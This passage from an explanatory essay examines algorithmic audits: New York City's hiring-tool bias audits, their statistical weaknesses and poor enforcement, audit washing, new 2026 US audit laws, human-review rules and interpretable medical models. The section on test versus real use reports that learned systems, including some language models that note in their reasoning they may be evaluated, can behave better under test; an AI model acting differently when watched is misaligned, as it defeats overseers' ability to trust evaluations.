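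Chance can easily move a ratio across the 0.8 line. With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.92. This is good evidence that the tool selects the second group less often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. With a tenth as many applicants, the interval would run from 0.39 to 1.43, which is too wide to show which group the tool selects less often. The city doesn't require auditors to publish a margin of error.

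Small groups make this problem worse. The first sample audit in the city's rules contains 23 ratios, and the only one below 0.8 is for 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, seven of whom the tool selected. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. The auditor could have omitted this ratio, because the rules allow that for any group that is less than 2% of the data. Omitting it removes a noisy figure but makes unfair treatment of a small group easier to overlook. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate.

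Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can miss a disparity if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 500 people apply from each of two groups, and 250 from each score above the median. The ratio between the two groups' shares is 1. But if the top 100 consist of 75 people from one group and 25 from the other, an employer that interviews only those 100 selects 15% of one group and 5% of the other, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting differences across the whole range of scores.

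### What the ratio leaves out

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose another 100 people in the first example applied without stating their group, and the tool selected 50 of them. The published impact ratio would still be 0.75. If all 100 belonged to the second group, counting them would raise that group's selection rate to 140 out of 400, or 35%, and its impact ratio to 0.875, above the four-fifths line. If they all belonged to the first group, counting them would lower the ratio to 0.72.

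Gerchick and colleagues use a similar calculation to find how far missing data could change a ratio. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, they assume that all the unknown applicants belong to that group. Its selection rate must then lie between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). For the second group, this gives a range of 22.5% to 47.5%. Dividing by the first group's 40% gives a ratio between 0.56 and 1.19, so either group could be at a disadvantage. Publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected would narrow this range, but the law doesn't require auditors to do so.

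Auditors who test only one tool also learn little about the whole hiring process. An applicant may pass through a CV filter, an online test and a recorded interview scored by software. If a group has an impact ratio of 0.9 at each stage, measured against the same comparison group, its overall ratio is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The process then falls below the four-fifths threshold even though each tool is above it.

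Even a complete and precise impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, half of each group would do the job well, and the tool selects 200 from each. The impact ratio is 1 whether all 400 would be good at the job or all 400 would be bad at it. Choosing people by lottery would also produce a ratio close to 1.

A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is unfair, because the skill it measures may be essential for the job and less common among one group's applicants. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces equal employment law, writes that the question for any screening method under US civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" To answer that, an auditor would need to know how people performed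 after they were hired, and nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have done.

### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Each audit covered one tool and type of job. Six people spent hundreds of hours searching, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Two of the researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, and the team published its data and code.

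In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. Some are probably due to chance, since each audit contains many comparisons and some groups are tiny.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Where an audit gave the number of unknown applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be. Under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. The second assumption is more plausible, although people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

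About three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data had no clear connection with hiring. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another's data gave every group the same selection rate. The city requires an explanation of how an auditor obtained test data, but it sets no standard for how realistic the data must be. An employer can therefore comply with that rule and still publish an audit that provides no information about its tool.

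Real data can also mislead when employers pool it. A tool may treat groups equally across ten companies combined but not at the one company that uses an unusually high cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different employers with many identical results, including some from JetBlue and Pfizer for tools made by HireVue. They think these results probably came from the same analyses. The law allows this, but applicants who read such a report often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer they are applying to.

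The researchers also couldn't find the legally required date when the employer began using the tool in 86% of the audits, and they couldn't identify the job in 62%. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. Auditors seem to have disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the comparison group. More ambitious criteria will need very careful definitions if auditors can't apply a one-line formula consistently.

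### How few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices that a tool was in use from 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although an industry report suggests that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software.

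These figures don't prove that any particular employer broke the law. If researchers find no audit on an employer's website, the employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its recruiters give other factors at least as much weight as the tool's output, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they can't see which employers the law covers.

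An employer that expects a bad result may also prefer not to commission an audit, or not to publish it. At $1,500 a day, the fine for using one tool without an audit comes to at most $547,500 a year, and the employer is fined only if the city detects the violation. A published low impact ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more.

The published audits probably make hiring tools look better than they are. *Null Compliance* reports that nearly all the audits its investigators found had ratios above 0.8, and suggests that this may be because employers can decide whether the law applies to them. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 ratios in that study were above 0.8. They also found that half of audits contain a ratio below 0.8. Both figures can be correct because one audit may contain 30 ratios.

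### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One reason may be that complaints didn't reach it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of them were misrouted, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

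Applicants would have trouble complaining even if the helpline worked perfectly. An applicant rejected by a tool sees only the rejection, and may not know that the employer used a tool or that the tool needed an audit.

The DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the DCWP had made too little use of technical help available from another city office.

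These are potential violations, and the true number may be lower. Employers that ignored the law altogether may be the larger problem, but neither review could find them because the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had depended on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carried out a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues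 collected, so their company would benefit from stricter enforcement.

The agency has since gained a more forceful commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over in early 2026. The mayor has also expanded the agency's budget, staff and technical capabilities. In a speech reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. But it gives more attention to pricing and subscriptions, so it isn't clear how high hiring tools rank among the agency's priorities.

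Stricter enforcement would bring more audits, and probably better ones. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could comply fully without changing anything unless applicants, journalists or lawyers acted on the reports.

### Audit washing

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if it leads people to believe that an inadequate system has been properly checked. This false assurance is called audit washing.

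Gerchick and colleagues found several claims that went well beyond the evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but its public report apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group and whether any data was missing. A dashboard for another tool showed every result in green, although the audit had used only test data. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

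If an auditor's published results are all passes, readers can't tell how hard the test is to fail. The auditor may have been lenient, but clients may also have fixed their tools before publication or kept bad results private.

An auditor can also produce a good result by choosing which data to analyse or which version of a model to test. Researchers cited by Gerchick and colleagues call this "discrimination-hacking". Companies did something similar on Chatbot Arena when they tested many models privately and published the best score. A law could discourage this in audits by making auditors register their data and methods before they calculate anything, so that readers would know about the attempts that came out badly.

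The claims also show a problem with the definite outcomes that Lam and colleagues want. Most people can understand "passed" more easily than a table of 23 ratios, but they may assume it means the auditor checked everything they care about. Gerchick and colleagues would let auditors who follow clear, published guidelines give a verdict. For Local Law 144, an honest verdict might be "no ratio below 0.8 among the 40% of applicants whose race we know", which would be less useful to a vendor for advertising than "passed".

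### Behaviour in a test and behaviour in use

Even an honest auditor tests one version of a system, on particular cases, at one time. As with stated accuracy, the result may not hold for other cases, for example when an employer uses a tool tested on applicants for office jobs to hire warehouse workers. An employer may also choose a different cut-off from the one tested, or the vendor may update the software soon after the audit. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a change in results between 2023 and 2024 reflected a change in the tool, because the reports gave no version number.

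People change their behaviour too. Recruiters who know an auditor will study this month's decisions may look more carefully at applicants with low scores, then return to their usual habits next month. Applicants who learn what a tool rewards may rewrite their CVs to suit it.

A system can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and switched on full pollution controls only while a test was running. A system that learns from examples may learn to do this without anyone programming it deliberately, if its training rewards good behaviour only in situations that look like tests. Some recent language models write in their reasoning that someone may be evaluating them, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

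Auditors can reduce this gap by using records from ordinary operation, preferably from before anyone knew the audit was coming. For this reason, Local Law 144 is right to give such records priority. But real applicants often don't state their race or sex, whereas an auditor who invents applicants knows both.

One way to get both benefits is to send the live system pairs of invented applications that are identical except for details such as a name that suggests the applicant's sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues mention that future laws could require such tests. If neither the software nor the recruiters can recognise the invented applications, the results cover the whole process as it normally works. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the first example, 40% against 30%, an auditor would need about 350 applications for each group if the two sets were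 independent, and somewhat fewer with matched pairs. Recruiters would also spend time assessing the invented applicants, and perhaps inviting them to interview.

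## Whether audits change trust and use

Few people who rely on an algorithm will read an audit report about it. A doctor or a recruiter may learn only that the system passed. How much they should conclude from that depends on how often the same audit passes systems that don't work properly.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of the systems on the market are sound. A lenient audit and a strict audit each pass 95% of the sound systems, but the lenient one also passes 60% of the unsound systems, while the strict one passes 10%. The table shows the results for 1,000 systems.

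| | Lenient audit | Strict audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound systems that pass | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Unsound systems that pass | 180 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Share of passing systems that are sound | 79% | 96% |

A buyer who picks a system at random has a 30% chance of getting an unsound one. That chance falls to 21% if the buyer picks only from systems that passed the lenient audit, and to 4% with the strict audit.

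Someone who sees only the word "audited" can't tell whether a system passed the lenient audit or the strict one. Both audits pass sound systems at the same rate, but the strict one fails more unsound systems. An auditor's pass rate is also a poor guide to its strictness, because it depends on how many of the systems it audits are sound. In the example, the lenient auditor passes about 85% of systems and the strict one 70%, but a strict auditor would pass about 87% if 90% of its clients' systems were sound.

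If half of all audits are lenient, a buyer who can't tell lenient audits from strict ones should be 86% confident in any system that passed. That is too much confidence in systems that passed a lenient audit and too little in those that passed a strict one.

### When the audited firm pays

The 86% figure applies when firms don't choose their auditor. If they can choose, a firm with an unsound system will prefer a lenient auditor, which gives it a 60% chance of passing instead of 10%. A firm with a sound system has a 95% chance either way, so it has no reason to pay extra for a strict audit. If every unsound system goes to a lenient auditor and the sound ones split evenly, a buyer who knows only that a system passed should be 79% confident that it is sound, the same as if every auditor were lenient.

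This changes if buyers can see which auditor a firm used. In the same example, every system that passed the strict audit would be sound, but only 65% of those that passed the lenient one would be. That is lower than the 70% of all systems that are sound, so firms with sound systems would start to prefer the strict auditor. Publishing how auditors work, and how often systems they passed later failed, could therefore create demand for strict audits.

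A voluntary seal with lax standards can be a warning sign, because it is most useful to sites that people would otherwise avoid. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of such seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without its certification.

Payment also affects auditors, who may lose a client if they fail it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report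 falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment.

### Why people may accept an audit anyway

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that audits can reassure people without informing them. Auditors can seldom check all of an organisation's work directly and often can't judge its quality, so they check the organisation's own controls, such as its procedures, approvals and records. Organisations respond by creating controls that are easy to check, whether or not these improve the work. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, quote Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

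A hospital might pass such an audit because it has an AI policy, a committee that meets monthly and a signed approval for each model. It could still be using Epic's first sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis at Michigan. The auditor would discover the problem only by asking how well the model worked on the hospital's own patients.

Power also argues that audits shift the need for trust from the people who do the work to the auditors, whom the public can't easily check either. When an audited organisation fails, people usually respond by demanding more auditing.

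Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) explains why people may trust a figure for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Experts whom outsiders respect can defend a decision by appealing to their own judgment, but officials who face suspicion need rules and calculations that seem to leave no room for favouritism. Quantification lets them make decisions "without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed increasingly formal cost-benefit analysis of dams and waterways as it came under attack from other agencies and private companies.

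Producing a number still involves a decision, because somebody chooses what to count. New York's auditors, for example, had to choose which groups to compare in an impact ratio. But the authority of numbers is partly justified, because a published calculation gives critics something specific to challenge, and a rule that applies to everyone makes favouritism harder.

Porter's account also fits the earlier evidence on blame. A manager who follows an audited score can defend a decision that turns out badly by pointing to the score and the audit, so an audit might increase reliance even if the manager doesn't believe the score.

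### The case of financial audit

Financial audit shows that a paid auditor can still provide useful information. Accountants follow detailed common standards, regulators inspect their work, and investors can sue them. In *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, Minnis (2011) studied private US companies, which can choose whether to have their accounts audited. Companies with audited accounts paid lower interest on their loans, and lenders gave more weight to audited figures when setting rates.

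Minnis also found that audited accounts predicted later cash flows better than unaudited ones. Some of this could be because better-run companies are more likely to choose an audit, but it is hard to explain all of these results if audits only reassure lenders without giving them information.

Standards and liability don't prevent every audit failure. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved Enron's misleading accounts and collapsed in 2002. Its collapse also showed other auditors how much they could lose.

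Auditors of algorithms have had much less guidance and oversight. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They wanted common standards, professional certification and legal consequences for auditors' misconduct. The groups opposed a bill on AI auditors, so they had a reason to stress the field's weaknesses, but the failure of New York's auditors to apply a one-line formula consistently supports their point.

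More standardisation also carries a risk. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) examine the audit rules in EU and UK laws on online platforms and warn that established audit firms, working to tight deadlines and through subcontractors, may reduce ambitious research methods to a standard product. Common standards make audits comparable, but if they cover only what is quick to check, they will produce the comfort that Power describes.

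### Experiments with labels and seals

Most experiments on AI certification measure what people say about a system, not whether they follow its output. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302 others about low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI. In the survey, a certification label raised people's trust and their stated willingness to use the AI in both cases, and more so when the stakes were high.

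The interviews suggest that the label could ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but did less to ease their worries about how well the AI worked. A label that mainly reassures people about their data shouldn't affect whether they override a recommendation, because for that decision they need to know how well the AI works.

In an online experiment reported in *In Seal We Trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Power's argument would predict this, since a seal can only transfer trust that people already have in its issuer. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood this type least.

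Who conducts an audit may matter for the same reason. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't regard companies' internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

There is little behavioural evidence. Neither experiment tested whether a label makes people follow right advice more often or wrong advice less often, and the trust people report doesn't show whether it does. Rechkemmer and Yin found that confidence scores changed what people believed but not how often they followed the model. Stated accuracy figures had only a small effect on reliance. A label contains less information than an accuracy figure, so its effect may be just as small.

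Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite a European survey of small and medium-sized companies in which 42% already used AI or algorithmic management and nearly half of employers distrusted AI for staffing decisions. These figures are weak evidence of a gap between attitudes and use, because the 42% includes uses other than staffing and the employers who distrust AI may be the ones who don't use it. The survey doesn't show whether an audit would have changed the employers' views.

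Supporters of auditing expect it to build trust. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, told CIO Dive that outside audits could do so and could make using AI feel less risky to companies. That is plausible for companies, which can read a full report and negotiate over its findings, but patients and job applicants can do neither.

Researchers could test the effect of audits on reliance directly by giving people advice from sound and unsound systems. Some systems would be labeled as having passed a strict audit, some as having passed a lenient one, and some would have no label. If people followed both labels equally, they would be reacting to the word "audited". A useful label would lead them to follow sound systems more often than unsound ones.

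### When an audit duty reduces use

A legal duty to audit can also lead organisations to stop using a tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported in 2024 that some New York employers had given up AI hiring tools to avoid the city's required bias audits. Its main source was Michael Schulman, a lawyer who had heard this from his clients. He gave no numbers, and lawyers may hear most from their most worried clients. Researchers can't easily count these employers, because outsiders can't distinguish them from employers that kept their tools and decided the law didn't apply.

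Withdrawal can be a good result if it removes unsound tools. In an invented example, an audit costs $10,000, a company may use its tool only if the tool passes, and the tool is worth $50,000 to a large company and $8,000 to a small one. With the pass rates used above, a large company that knows its tool is unsound can expect $5,000 from a strict audit (10% of $50,000), which is less than the fee, so it gives up the tool. It can expect $30,000 from a lenient audit (60% of $50,000), so it applies. A small company gives up even a sound tool under either audit, because the fee is more than the tool is worth.

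New York's law is worse at removing unsound tools because it sets no minimum standard for them to meet, so it mainly discourages employers who fear the cost, the publicity or a lawsuit.

The effect on applicants also depends on what replaces the tool. Some of Schulman's clients worried about reaching fewer diverse candidates, particularly in private equity and investment banking, where firms have often hired through alumni associations and word of mouth. The city's law doesn't require audits of those methods, so an employer could avoid the audit by returning to a process that is more biased than the tool.

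### The audit laws of 2026

Three US state laws passed in 2026 will make AI audits more common. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to have one, and California sets rules for the auditors.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | 6 July 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Main effect | Large developers need an annual independent audit | The state can designate expert auditors | Auditors must register and follow rules on independence |
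| Key date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria for designation by 1 January 2028 | Registration from 1 January 2029 |
| Does it require a company to have an audit? | Yes | No | No |

The Illinois law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of such models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and explains any failures. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state and publish a redacted version with a summary.

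According to the Assembly committee's analysis, auditors also get access to all the materials they reasonably need. They must describe their methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. These rules would help a reader tell a strict audit from a lenient one, as long as the developer doesn't redact the important parts.

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the law as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but each developer still writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer followed its framework without establishing that the model is safe. This is close to the checking of controls that Power describes, and readers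 who take "substantially complied" to mean "safe" will be too confident in the model.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, so bad publicity may be a greater threat.

California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows them to charge the companies they assess market rates but bans payment that depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though a company that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

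The most important change to SB 813 reduced the legal benefit of passing an audit. An early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) called this civil immunity. This protection would have been most valuable to developers who expected lawsuits, so it would have increased demand for lenient auditors. Under the final law, an audit that meets the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm.

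California also dropped a plan to write the standards itself. The trade group BSA welcomed amendments in August 2026 that removed a proposed safety commission and state standards for AI systems, though it still considered the framework premature. The state will now judge the auditors' competence without defining what a safe system is. Two designated auditors could therefore apply different tests, and a buyer who knows only that one of them approved a system won't know how strict the test was.

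AB 1405 deals more directly with independence. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law must first register with the state. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Reasonable payment from the client does not by itself count as a conflict. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars this only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the client afterwards has a reason to be lenient.

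AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. That list would have helped readers of New York's audits, where auditors gave verdicts without knowing most applicants' race or sex. But the auditor must give the report to the client, not to the public, so the client could still advertise that it passed without disclosing the limitations.

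None of these laws uses the remedy from Gujarat, where auditors didn't depend on the factories for their work or pay. A proposal from Anthropic, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, would come closer by funding evaluators through government or pooled money. OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three laws but would prefer federal rules, according to MLex (2026). A bill in Congress would require audits nationally and override state laws on the same subjects, but it had not advanced by September 2026.

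### Human review as a safeguard

Legislators also try to make algorithmic decisions trustworthy by requiring a person to review them. California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, will require this from 1 July 2027 for decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. HR Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements".

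Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker must receive notice that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

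The law doesn't define "solely" or "primarily", so an employer might claim that its managers gave the output less weight than they did. But once someone shows that the employer used a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. New York's hiring law has no such provision.

A greater weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing someone for slow work because a faulty scanner missed a third of their parcels. A reviewer who checks only the scanner's records will find that they match the recommendation, but asking the supervisor or counting the parcels may reveal the fault. The law mentions sources such as supervisors' evaluations and witness interviews but doesn't require the reviewer to use them.

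Suppose a system recommends discipline in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 200. If reviewers catch 14% of the errors, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, they stop 28 of the wrong decisions. The share of disciplinary decisions that are wrong falls only from 20% to 18%. The other 172 workers are notified that a person corroborated the output, which may discourage them from challenging the decision.

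Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including tools for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

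Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to employment and most other high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires more of the reviewer than SB 947 does, and it identifies over-reliance as a problem. But being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Aloisi and De Stefano add that the Act doesn't cover every tool employers use to manage people. They want a separate EU law giving workers a right to independent human review.

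Ben Green objects to relying on human oversight as a safeguard at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 oversight policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Human review can then do harm by making a flawed tool seem acceptable. A government can answer criticism of the tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

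Green's claim that reviewers perform badly has better evidence than his claim that review legitimises flawed tools. Many experiments show people accepting wrong advice, but it is much harder to test whether a government would have abandoned a particular tool without the promise of human review. Reviewers also sometimes succeed, as child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did when a software fault produced wrong scores.

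Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. An employer covered by SB 947 could collect such evidence by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations into its reviewers' work, without acting on them, and counting how many the reviewers reject.

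## Why measured accuracy is not understanding

Someone who knows exactly how accurate an algorithm is may still not know which factors it uses or how it combines them. They also may not know why it gave a particular output, or which kinds of case it tends to get wrong.

People can know how a tool works without recognizing its errors, and vice versa. A nurse may know that a thermometer reads too low after the patient has had a cold drink but not know how its sensor works. Someone else may be able to recite a pricing formula but not notice that it gives an absurd price for an unusual house.

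| Decision | What the person most needs to know |
| --- | --- |
| Whether to override the algorithm in one case | When it fails |
| Whether to challenge a rejected loan application | Why it gave this output |
| Whether to put the algorithm to a new use, or how to repair it | How it works and where its data came from |

A stated accuracy figure provides none of this. It is enough to decide whether to always or never follow the algorithm, but only if the new cases and the purpose match those of the test.

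### The pneumonia models

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US health project from the mid-1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for doctors to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs in ways too complicated for people to follow. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a single weight.

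The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients because a different model, made up of readable rules, included a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But doctors who relied on the rule would have sent these patients home without the treatment that lowered their risk.

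Testing on held-out data can't reveal that a model's low risk prediction depends on the treatment patients received. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if doctors treated them at home, but only 5% die in intensive care. A model trained on the records predicts 5%, and the prediction matches the held-out records because those patients went to intensive care too. If doctors then use the prediction to send asthmatic patients home, 20% of them will die. Correcting the model would probably lower its measured accuracy, so a buyer who compared AUCs would choose the dangerous version.

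The pattern is right for some purposes. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care that patients usually get. A doctor deciding on admission instead needs to know what would happen if that care changed.

The researchers could have repaired the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could change the weight it gave to asthma.

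For the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died, to train a model that people can read. It adds up a score for each feature and for some pairs of features:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death and *β*₀ is a baseline. Each *f* is a curve or a coloured grid that a doctor can look at. Above 41.5°C, for example, the temperature curve adds at least 1 to the score, enough to raise a 10% risk to about 23%.

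The table gives AUCs for this task and for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. LogitBoost and random forests both combine many small decision trees.

| Model | Can people read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |
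| The additive model | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on this work, the old neural network had probably learned such patterns too. Nobody noticed in the 1990s because the rule-based model had no rules about chest pain. The researchers' caution about the network seems justified.

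Reading a model helps people see which patterns to question, but it doesn't explain those patterns. It took medical knowledge to recognise the asthma pattern as a result of treatment, and Caruana and colleagues say the other two patterns need further investigation. The records also can't show what the corrected scores should be if hardly any asthmatic patients in them went without intensive care.

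People can test a neural network without being able to read it. Comparing its predictions for the same patient with and without asthma would have exposed the problem, but somebody would have had to think of that test first. With 46 features, there are 1,035 pairs of features to try. In a readable model, people can see every pattern it uses, including those nobody thought to look for.

### Do people decide better when they can see how a model works?

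Experts who inspect a model before release have time to look for bad patterns, but most users see the model while deciding a case. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants to test whether transparency helps in that situation.

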